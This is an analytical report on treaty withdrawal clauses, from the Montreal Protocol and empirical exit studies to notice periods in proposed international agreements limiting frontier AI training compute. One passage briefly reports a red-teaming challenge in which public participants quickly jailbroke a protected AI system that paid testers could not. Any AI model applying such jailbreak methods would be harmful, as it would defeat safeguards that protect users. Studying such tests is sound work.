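Some treaties make withdrawal less attractive by restricting trade with all non-members, even though the restrictions don't mention withdrawal. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its members to stop importing those chemicals from non-members. Members later also banned exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports of goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

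A member may leave after four years on one year's notice. It would then face the same restrictions as a state that had never joined, without any vote, complaint or finding of fault. Customs officials would apply the restrictions, and no state friendly to the departing member could veto them.

The pressure to join grows with membership. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country exports refrigerators worth 100 units a year and that staying outside the protocol saves its industry 50. If members buy 30 units' worth, the country loses less by staying out than it saves. If they buy 70, it should join, and once inside it has the same reason not to leave. If several large importers left, other members would lose less trade by leaving too.

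Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and none has left. Its trade limits probably helped, but the protocol also set up a fund in 1990 that paid developing countries to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and China and India joined within the next two years. Chemical companies had also found substitutes, so compliance became cheap.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same idea to weapons. Members may not transfer the most dangerous chemicals to outsiders. Since April 2000 they have also been barred from trading with outsiders in a second group, which includes an ingredient of mustard gas also used in inks and dyes. They may still sell outsiders more common chemicals if the buyer certifies a peaceful use. The American chemical industry lobbied for the convention, warning in 1997 that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States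 stayed out. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside the convention, so the lost trade has not outweighed their other reasons for staying out. Trade limits work best on a state that wants the goods, cannot easily make them and has few outsiders to buy from. They also depend on members' willingness to forgo sales. In 1992 the main nuclear exporters agreed not to supply countries that kept some of their nuclear plants closed to inspectors. This shut out India, which never joined the NPT. In 2008, at American urging, the exporters exempted India, although it kept its nuclear weapons.

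## What the data show about exits

A single case, such as the return of UN sanctions on Iran, cannot show whether exit terms usually work. Researchers have therefore counted exits across thousands of treaties and compared agreements that lasted with those that did not. Most of this work covers treaties of every kind, only a small share of them security treaties.

### How often states leave

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, made the first systematic count of withdrawals from multilateral treaties. Using the records of the United Nations and other bodies, he found 1,547 exits between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left some multilateral treaty every ten days on average. These figures suggest that exit is uncommon but routine, although lawyers had generally described it as an extraordinary step. The number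 of exits grew over the decades, but so did the number of states and treaties. As a share of all ratifications made up to that point, exits stayed level or fell slightly.

Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member by the end of 2004. Helfer infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many parties, which then leave in groups. That is plausible, but the two counts are not fully comparable, because the 1,547 exits include departures from treaties as old as 1900 and the 191 treaties all date from after 1945.

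Helfer also found that older treaties lose members more often. Of the 265 concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 percent had lost at least one member, compared with almost none of the newest. He suggests that treaties may have an average "shelf life". A simpler explanation is that a treaty from 1946 had almost sixty years to lose a member, while a treaty from 2002 had two.

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, used the UN's published treaty series to study the effects of withdrawal. In the working paper behind that article, Schmidt counts 1,430 withdrawals against 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010, or one for every 52. Another researcher using UN records over a similar period reached a rate that differs from Schmidt's by a factor of more than two, so the figure is safe to use only as a rough estimate.

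Helfer's count leaves out bilateral treaties, so it does not include the American exit from the ABM Treaty. It also leaves out treaties without an exit clause, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which North Korea tried to leave in 1997. Notices that states revoked before they took effect are excluded too, even when the notice won concessions. The United States, for example, gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, and revoked the notice after getting the changes it wanted. The count does include departures from obsolete conventions, each weighted the same as a departure from the NPT. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* separates two patterns of withdrawal, which is a reason not to treat a single exit rate as a measure of one kind of behaviour.

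### How drafters choose the terms

*Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) reviews a field in which researchers first asked whether the law lets a state leave a treaty, and later asked why negotiators write the exit terms they do. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) compared notice periods with waiting periods, which set how long a state must be a member before it may give notice. The Paris Agreement, for example, has a three-year waiting period.

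Barbara Koremenos analysed a random sample of 234 agreements in a 2016 book. Helfer reports that she found longer notice periods more likely in treaties that address an enforcement problem, and longer waiting periods more likely in treaties that address a commitment problem. In an enforcement problem, each party would gain by cheating while the others comply, and long notice gives the others time to respond. In a commitment problem, a government worries that it or its successors will later be tempted to break the agreement. For example, a government that promises foreign investors not to seize their property may want to do so after the factories are built. A waiting period keeps it from withdrawing during the years when that temptation is strongest.

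Koremenos's finding suggests that arms control treaties should have long notice periods, because arms control is close to a pure enforcement problem. Most of the major ones, however, require only three to six months' notice. Her finding is a tendency across treaties of all kinds and may not hold for this small group. It also describes what drafters chose, not whether their choices kept any state in a treaty.

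The best-known theory of why flexibility helps comes from Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, who published a mathematical model of trade agreements in 2001. They studied the escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend a trade concession when imports hurt a domestic industry. They argued that governments unsure of the political pressures they will face can reach an agreement more easily if it has such a clause, provided that a government loses something by using it.

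An invented example shows why the size of the penalty for escaping a commitment matters. A government considers a deep tariff cut. In nine years out of ten, going back on the cut would gain it 4 units of political support. In the tenth year, a slump raises the gain to 30. If the penalty is 2 units, the government escapes every year and the cut is worth nothing to its partners. If the penalty is 50, it never escapes, and a government that foresees the slump may agree only to a shallow cut. If the penalty is 10, it keeps the cut for nine years and escapes in the tenth, so both sides can accept the deep cut. The old world trade rules imposed a real penalty by requiring an escaping state to compensate its partners or accept equivalent retaliation.

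Helfer applies similar reasoning to withdrawal clauses, but the argument is weaker there than in its original form for two reasons. An escape clause suspends one promise while the agreement continues, whereas a state that leaves an arms control treaty may build weapons that it will not give up again. Few treaties outside trade can formally penalize a state for leaving, so drafters rely on lost benefits and damaged relations to discourage it. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how strict a treaty's limits would have been without its exit clause.

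### What leaving costs the state that leaves

Schmidt's study is the most careful attempt to measure damaged relations. It covers unilateral exits, in which one state leaves a multilateral treaty and the others remain bound. For each exit, Schmidt took the treaties that the departing state had already ratified and counted how many of them other states ratified each year. Since the departing state had already joined these treaties, a fall in this number means that the other states were holding back.

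Those ratifications might fall for reasons unrelated to the exit, so Schmidt used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. The working paper includes a small example. Before state C leaves a treaty, its two fellow members each join it in an average of 1.5 other treaties. Afterwards the average is 0.5, a fall of 1. For four states outside the treaty, the average falls by only 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. That smaller fall is roughly what would have happened anyway, so C lost half a treaty per member because of the exit.

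Schmidt's comparison used 222 exits between 1945 and 2010. It included only the first departure from each treaty, because one exit makes others more likely and members might change their behaviour in expectation of the next. For each remaining member, Schmidt looked for states outside the treaty that had been similar in the four years before the exit in trade with the departing state, military and economic power, level of democracy and the number of treaties already shared with that state.

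Members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the departing state over the seven years after the exit than the outsiders' record would predict. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and reached 9.8 percent in the fourth year. Schmidt's summary of the published article gives 7 to 8 percent. In the working paper's example of a typical treaty with 25 members, they make 339 ratifications alongside the departing state over seven years, instead of the 368 they would have made without the exit. That is a little over one treaty fewer for each member. The effect is real if the method is sound, but it is too small to keep a government in a treaty when it thinks its security is at stake.

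Governments outside the treaty did not react measurably. This counts against the common view that a state which leaves a treaty gets a reputation for unreliability, because withdrawals are public and a bad reputation should put off outsiders as well as members. The results also count against the view that exits only reflect relations that had already soured, since members would then have begun holding back before the notice. Schmidt tested this by treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier and found no significant fall in that period.

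Schmidt attributes the difference to members' direct experience of the withdrawal. They had exchanged promises with the departing state and watched it abandon its own. They then had to defend the treaty in public, which drew them into the quarrel, and they lost the practical benefits of the state's cooperation. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, the remaining participants expressed disappointment. The prime minister of Australia, which was not a party to the deal, also regretted the decision but noted that President Trump had long promised it.

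The working paper adds the case of France, which in 1966 withdrew from the agreement governing allied forces on its territory. When President de Gaulle told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops had to leave, Rusk asked whether that included the dead in the military cemeteries. President Johnson had ordered his officials not to retaliate, but American and West German officials still pressed France for greater concessions. Japan's leading English-language newspaper reported no comment on the dispute from Japanese officials in two months, and the Soviet ambassador offered France an alliance. NATO members ratified fewer treaties alongside France from 1966, but the number had recovered by 1972, two years after de Gaulle died. De Gaulle's personal quarrel with the allies may explain part of the drop, but Schmidt finds that a change of leader makes little difference in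 the wider data.

The effect was larger when a major power left, when the treaty had at least twenty members, and when the state was leaving an international organisation. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields, much more than exits from human rights and environmental treaties did. Schmidt attributes this to the direct losses members suffer when a trade or military partner leaves.

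The study has several limits as evidence about arms control. Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, against 121 from economic ones. The working paper combines the two groups, so its result for "economic and security" treaties is mostly about economic treaties. The data stop in 2010, before the exits from the INF, Open Skies and landmine treaties, and exclude treaties with only two parties, such as the INF Treaty. The placebo test cannot rule out that a sudden event, such as a new government hostile to its neighbours, caused both the exit and the cooling of relations in the same year. Ratifications are also an indirect measure of cooperation, since governments make informal deals that never reach the UN's records.

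### What makes agreements last

Studies of treaty durability use survival analysis, a method that doctors developed to compare how long patients live. Researchers estimate the risk that an agreement ends in each year, given that it has lasted until then. Agreements still in force at the end of the study count as having survived at least that long, so researchers do not have to discard them or guess when they will end.

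In *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), Leeds and Savun tracked 304 bilateral military alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 and recorded when and how they ended. One side broke or abandoned 105, and the partners renegotiated 75. Another 47 ran their agreed course, and 33 ended because a third country had taken over one of the members. The remaining 44 were still in force in 2001 or had passed into a new agreement with the same main duties.

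The table shows how much each feature raised or lowered the yearly risk of an ending, with the other features held constant. An early ending means the partners broke or renegotiated the alliance before its scheduled end date.

| Feature | Ending | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A member forms an alliance with another state | Early ending | +226% |
| A member's share of world power changes by over 10% | Early ending | +88% |
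| The outside threat to a member falls sharply | Early ending | +62% |
| A member's political institutions change | Early ending | +53% |
| The text sets a term or conditions for ending | Renegotiation | +168% |
| The alliance also covers non-military matters | Violation | −62% |
| One member is a major power and the other is not | Violation | −59% |
| The members are democracies | Violation | −55% |

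The first four rows show changes since the partners signed and suggest that alliances end mostly because the reasons for them have gone. Leeds and Savun warn that the largest of the four figures is probably misleading, since a government that looks for a new ally may already be unhappy with the old one. The figure for outside threats depends on how large a fall in threat they count.

The other rows bear more directly on drafting. Partners that had set a fixed term were much more likely to replace the alliance with a new agreement, which supports using fixed terms to prompt renegotiation, though New START shows that this can fail. Linking the alliance to trade or other matters made it harder to abandon, because a state that left would lose those benefits too. Two results went against Leeds and Savun's expectations. Alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime were more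 likely to end in violation, and Leeds and Savun have no clear explanation for this. Formal ratification made renegotiation less likely but did not make violation any less likely.

That last finding seems to conflict with Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which compares how long treaties and executive agreements made by the United States last. Treaties require Senate approval, while the president may conclude executive agreements with the approval of a simple majority in both houses of Congress, under an earlier law or sometimes alone. Nyarko analysed all 7,966 agreements that the US government listed as in force from 1982 to 2012 and found that treaties lasted significantly longer, even after allowing for other features that could affect duration.

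The two studies measure different things. Nyarko treats the time an agreement stays in force as a sign of its reliability. Leeds and Savun object to that measure for alliances because the alliances that ran their agreed course had the shortest average life in their sample. A two-year executive agreement to build a research station may end because the station is finished, so its end is not evidence of whether the United States keeps its word. Leeds and Savun's own measure has a comparable weakness. It counts any one-sided ending before the scheduled date as a violation, which may include some withdrawals that the alliance allowed.

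Nyarko's explanation also limits what drafters can learn from the result. He argues that getting the Senate's consent takes considerable political effort, so a president who seeks it signals a serious commitment. If that is right, treaties last longer partly because presidents choose the harder route for promises they already mean to keep. Sending every agreement to the Senate would weaken the signal, and agreements the president cared little about might last no longer than before.

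### Whether exits kill organisations

In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas applied survival analysis to 532 international organisations between 1815 and 2014. They included only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. They counted an organisation as dead if it stopped operating without a successor, which excludes the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade because the World Trade Organization replaced it.

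A single departure made no detectable difference to an organisation's survival. Of the 130 organisations that ceased to exist, only 12 had lost a member beforehand. The departing state later rejoined in 40 percent of withdrawals. Seychelles, for example, left a southern African development body in 2003 to save money and returned when its economy improved.

When a third of an organisation's members left, its risk of death was about three times as high as when none or very few left. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization lost seven members between 1972 and 1978 and died in 1985. But in most years with a withdrawal, fewer than one member in ten left, so the estimate for mass departures relies on a few cases. States may also leave as a group because an organisation is already failing, which would make their exits a symptom of failure as well as a cause.

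Most surprisingly, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that when a regional power, such as Brazil in South America or the United States in North America, withdraws from an organisation, the organisation's risk of death falls by about 100 percent. The data contain 39 such cases, counted by organisation and year, and no organisation died in the year that a regional power left. They suggest that the shock prompts the other members to reform, or that the departing power finds it has overestimated its leverage and returns.

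The absence of immediate deaths among these 39 cases is weak evidence that a regional power's exit strengthens an organisation. Only about 0.7 percent of organisations died in any given year, so if the exits had no effect, one would expect 39 × 0.007 = 0.27 deaths, and the chance of seeing none would be about 76 percent. Two of the organisations did die later. The figures are equally consistent with the exits making no difference.

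Some institutions decay after the United States leaves, while others survive. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) tries to explain the difference by whether other states can take the lead and how much authority the institution has. That fits Open Skies, which still operates without the United States. Public opinion may also help institutions survive. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, reports that support around the world stays largely intact after an American withdrawal, and considers a cascade of exits unlikely. However, governments do not always follow public opinion, and Schmidt studied only first exits because of earlier evidence that one departure makes others more likely.

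### Chosen clauses and rare exits

None of these studies shows what would happen if negotiators lengthened a treaty's notice period, because negotiators choose the terms they expect to need. Suppose 50 treaties are between friendly states and 50 are between rivals. The friendly states settle for three months' notice, and 2 of their treaties lose a member. With three months' notice, 15 of the rivals' treaties would lose a member, so the rivals insist on twelve months, which reduces the number to 10. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that treaties with long notice lose members five times as often, even though long notice prevented a third of the exits that would otherwise have happened among rivals.

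Conversely, a strict clause may seem to hold together a treaty that would have lasted anyway, because states that never intend to leave have little reason to resist strict terms. Peacock and colleagues describe a theory that long notice periods should draw more states into environmental treaties. Testing it involves the same problem, since drafters may write longer periods into treaties that were already attractive.

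Researchers can allow for differences they can measure, such as trade, power and democracy. They can't easily measure how much the negotiators trusted one another, which probably influences both the exit clause and the treaty's fate. Schmidt's method deals with part of this problem by comparing members of a treaty with similar states outside it, but it measures the consequences of leaving rather than the effect of the clause. Isolating that effect would require similar treaties whose exit terms differed by chance, but negotiators choose those terms deliberately.

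The small number of security exits also makes it hard to tell how often leaving a treaty damages relations. Schmidt's data include only nine. If leaving badly damaged relations in exactly half of all cases, a researcher could easily observe anywhere from two to seven bad outcomes among nine exits. The low and high ends of that range would support opposite conclusions about whether leaving usually does serious damage.

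Including the exits since 2010 would add less evidence than their number suggests, because many of them are connected. Five states left the landmine convention within eight months for much the same reason, and Russia left Open Skies because the United States had. Many of the best-known exits were also by the United States, so it is hard to tell whether they show how states in general behave when a treaty lets them leave or how the United States behaves.

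## Duration and notice terms for an AI agreement

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, so researchers cannot study withdrawals from one. Exit terms for such a treaty exist only in proposals by private authors. Governments have made weaker arrangements on AI, and at least one is a treaty with an exit clause.

### What exists in December 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 35, a party may denounce the convention at any time, without giving a reason, by notifying the Council's Secretary General. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a state that gave notice on 10 March would leave on 1 July. The convention does not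 cover national defence, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, so leaving it would free a state from few of the duties a security treaty would impose.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. According to AP, the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord binds no state, and because it is voluntary, a company could abandon it without giving notice.

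The United States and China are only talking about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new dialogue would meet by November. The two governments had also discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said in a television interview that both men favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

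The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Either side could drop such an understanding without telling the other. A treaty also seems unlikely soon because Trump opposes what he calls "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

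### A permanent limit with a year's notice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a full draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the number of calculations used to train a model, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ceiling is low by recent standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable.

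Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration. A party may withdraw under the usual supreme-interests clause by giving the coalition's technical body 12 months' notice. Unlike the NPT, the draft does not require the departing state to name the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw.

Scher and colleagues want barriers to exit because other states might follow if one left to race for superintelligence. They chose a 12-month notice period so that the departing state has time to help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. As part of this, the state would give up or disable its AI chips. They cite the 90 days' notice in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the one year in the Outer Space Treaty as precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty is a better precedent for long notice because it required two years from powers that owned the warships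 it limited.

The limits would not loosen with time. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could amend the agreement by consensus, so either country could block any relaxation. Its amendments would also bind every other party. India, for example, might be held to stricter limits than it had agreed to, without having had a vote. The right to withdraw would therefore matter more to states outside the Council than to the two that can veto changes.

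### A five-year term with four months' notice

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar compute limit but focuses on how it should end. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, while some states with weaker AI industries have not. He also assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but expect AI to bring large economic gains. They would therefore want both a limit and a way to lift it.

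Finke recommends a five-year term. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose relaxation conditions, tests that would raise the limit once developers or governments met them. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw earlier over extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

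Finke takes the idea of an agreement made in two stages from the ozone treaties. Governments first signed a 1985 convention that committed them mainly to research, and two years later they added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, with limits first and the rules for lifting them later, because AI is advancing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. He wants the parties to approve those rules themselves, since the organisation might otherwise make them too strict or too lax.

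Before settling on this design, Finke graded seven conditions for ending or relaxing a limit. He asked whether governments or companies could meet each condition only when the danger had really fallen (accuracy), whether everyone could tell that they had met it (verifiability), how much freedom it left each state, and whether earlier treaties had used it successfully. The columns list these criteria in his order of importance.

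| Way to end or relax the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
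| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Finke does not add up the grades. As a rough check, if each grade earns one to three points and the four criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, progress in preparedness scores highest with 23 points, a fixed term scores 19, and withdrawal over extraordinary events scores lowest with 17. Finke's plan uses both of these low-scoring devices, so it depends on the new organisation turning "preparedness" into a test that all the parties accept.

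The parties to an AI agreement will find it hard to judge when a limit can safely be lifted. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None of them found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded within five days. If the parties had relied on the paid testers' results, they would have lifted the limit too early.

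### Why the notice periods differ

Finke bases his four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre for them. The signatories should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a much larger, one-gigawatt centre would take twelve. He uses the shorter time. He acknowledges that construction may get faster, and that his argument assumes the signatories cannot reliably prevent or predict the outsider's build-up.

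A four-month notice period is shorter than the notice in roughly seven out of ten of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. It is one month longer than the three months that Article X of the NPT requires, which Finke's appendix wrongly gives as six.

Finke needs notice to be short enough for a member to leave before an outsider catches up, while Scher and colleagues need it to be long enough for the other members to make sure that the departing state is not racing. A quick exit matters less under Scher and colleagues' agreement, because the draft lets members stop an outsider's project, by force as a last resort.

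The better notice period depends on whether a member or an outsider is more likely to race. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country is about two years behind. While that gap lasts, a member could give a year's notice and still leave before an outsider caught up, so the longer period looks safer at first. But a limit on the leaders lets others close the gap, which would strengthen the case for a shorter period over time.

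An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and would enter into force with only two ratifications.

| Term | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
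| Must the state give reasons? | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Notice | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| How the limit can rise | An agency finds that it can build advanced AI safely | The Executive Council agrees | The parties accept conditions and then meet them |

### An agreement with no exit clause

Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is a poor example, since Japan ended it for all parties by giving notice.

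Even if every state had joined, a member might want to leave because another was cheating, or because a new government thought the danger was exaggerated. Finke warns that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it. He cites the UN Charter as a treaty with no provision for ending it, yet Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving the United Nations. It returned the following year.

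Finke thinks that if an agreement had no exit clause and an outsider caught up, a member might plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The plea would probably fail, because negotiators who had discussed the danger could hardly claim they had not foreseen it, and the outsider's progress would not change what the limit required of members.

### How quickly a state could pass the limit

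Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Chips do not run at full speed during training, so assume they reach 40 percent of the maximum. Together they perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips and for a training run 500 times the limit.

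| Chips in use | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 16 | 5 years | About 2,500 years |

A state that leaves a missile treaty still has to build the missiles, but a state leaving an AI agreement could start a banned training run almost at once. Both AI proposals let members keep their chips running to operate existing models, and a state could switch those chips to training. If it did this on the day it gave notice, it would pass the limit before other governments had met to discuss the notice. By the end of Finke's four-month notice period, it would have performed about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 400 times the limit. Twelve months' notice would give it three times as long to train while the other parties were still bound.

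Notice therefore protects the other parties only if the departing state's chips stay monitored or disabled until the notice period ends. The monitoring must also continue if that state tries to suspend the agreement. When the United States gave notice under the INF Treaty, it suspended its obligations on the same day. A government could do the same with an AI agreement and shut out the monitors. Article XV of the MIRI draft does not mention suspension, but drafters could add a sentence barring it during the notice period.

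Secret chips are a separate danger, because a state that hid 1,000 of them could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a month. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, since 16 H100s would need five years to reach the limit.

If the chips stay under monitoring, other states that own chips would need little time to prepare, because they could resume training as quickly as the departing state. They would use the notice period mainly to negotiate. States without chips of their own could not catch up in either four or twelve months.

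### What would count as an extraordinary event

The discovery that another member was secretly training a model above the limit would fit the withdrawal clause best. Such training would break the agreement's central rule, and in 1963 American officials usually gave a violation as their example of an extraordinary event. But the accusing government might refuse to publish its evidence, as the United States did with the flight data on Russia's 9M729 missile.

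Finke's scenario, in which an outsider catches up, also relates to the subject of the agreement. But the usual clause covers events that "have jeopardized" a state's interests, and an outsider that has only begun building a data centre may not meet that test because it has not yet trained anything. A member that waited for the finished model might leave too late. Drafters could avoid the problem by naming a measurable trigger, such as an outsider acquiring a certain number of chips.

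A new training method that made small models dangerous would also be an extraordinary event, but it would call for a lower limit, so leaving the agreement would be a poor response. Miotti's draft provides for a review of the limit at least once a year, and Scher and colleagues would let the technical body revise it unless the Executive Council objects.

Ordinary rivalry could also give a state grounds to withdraw. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. If an agreement limiting compute had been in force, China could have argued that the restrictions were directly related to its subject. Washington could have cited the "dangerous" Chinese models that Bessent blames for cyberattacks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.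 Neither complaint involves a training run above the limit. A narrower clause could require the events to concern banned training or the chips needed for it, though each state would still decide for itself whether they did.

Miotti's draft would require a withdrawing government to name an event in writing, which might embarrass a government that had only changed its mind about the danger and had no event to cite. Under the MIRI draft, that government could leave without naming one.

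### Stockpiling before an expiry date

Finke recognises that a fixed term has drawbacks. AI developers who were confident that governments would not renew the agreement could spend its last years preparing to expand. He suggests that the parties might have to amend the limits to cover such preparation, which would make the limits harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know when to concentrate their pressure, because the end date would be known.

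A cap on training runs does not limit how many chips a state may own. In the illustrative example, a state with 100,000 chips would need 145 days after expiry to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a state with a million would need two weeks. Each side would therefore have a reason to buy chips before the end date, and each would see the other's purchases as a sign that it did not intend to renew. Because newer chips quickly outperform older ones, most of the buying would probably come in the last year or two.

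Developers could also accumulate better training methods, which are much harder for inspectors to count. If these methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a given number of calculations would achieve as much as 243 (3⁵) times that number would have at the start. Progress would probably be slower under a limit, since researchers could not test their ideas in the largest runs. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by banning the research. Finke's limit leaves the research legal, and he expects AI to keep improving while the limit is in force.

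Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead lasted, the United States would have less to lose than China if the agreement expired, which would give it a stronger position in negotiating an extension.

Finke would have the parties decide only when the five years are over. If they decided earlier, builders could wait for the decision before starting work. Deciding a year before the end would leave enough time to build even a gigawatt data centre, on the fastest current plan.

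## Raising the cost of leaving an AI agreement

Notice alone would not stop a departing state from starting a banned training run, so several proposals try to give states more to lose by leaving an AI agreement, or to ensure that a state that leaves has no means left to race.

### Giving up the chips

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state, during its 12 months' notice, to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place outside its territory that the Executive Council approves, or to make them permanently inoperable.

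Scher and colleagues say they found no withdrawal clause that goes this far. The nearest precedent is a proposal by the European Union and Japan that a state leaving the NPT should return imported nuclear equipment, but the Security Council never made this mandatory. The MIRI draft also covers equipment the state built itself.

The duty applies whatever a state's reason for leaving. A member that left because another was cheating would have to scrap its chips while the cheat kept its own. A government that left because it had come to think the danger exaggerated would have to shut down the chips that its banks and hospitals used. Scher and colleagues could answer that a cheated member should use the draft's dispute procedure instead of leaving. But few governments would choose a lawful exit that required them to give up their AI industry. A state determined to race would break the agreement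 or claim to suspend it, so the duty would mainly give the other members early warning. If a departing state had not begun dismantling its chips within a few weeks, they could suspect that it planned to race.

The draft's voting rules also leave a gap, because the United States or China could leave and still veto every destination proposed for its own chips. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Executive Council acts by unanimous consensus, and the withdrawal article does not take away a departing member's vote.

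### Force against a state that has left

The draft's Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if credible evidence shows that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, governments must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb facilities. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and it may not annex territory or seek regime change. Other parties promise not to retaliate. Under the withdrawal article, a state that has left can still face all of these measures.

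Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of these had the target's consent, and the 2025 strikes left inspectors unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues also cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, which did not involve force, as a precedent for action against a state that has already left a treaty.

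The UN Charter bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself "if an armed attack occurs". The draft claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would arrive quickly. But training a model is not an armed attack, and in 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, and a defender of the draft could argue that nobody would get a later chance to stop a superintelligence. That argument depends on how near and certain the danger is, which the departing state would probably dispute.

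Advance consent does not solve the problem either. A treaty can create duties that survive withdrawal, as the Energy Charter Treaty does, but the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The draft's safeguard against abuse is a review by the Executive Council. If that review also requires consensus, the United States could block a finding against an American strike.

A threat of force would put the most pressure on states without nuclear weapons. Nobody is likely to bomb data centres in the United States or China, which hold most of the chips. MIRI concedes in a post on non-member states that governments with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted they could stop a rogue project.

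### Licences and shut-off switches

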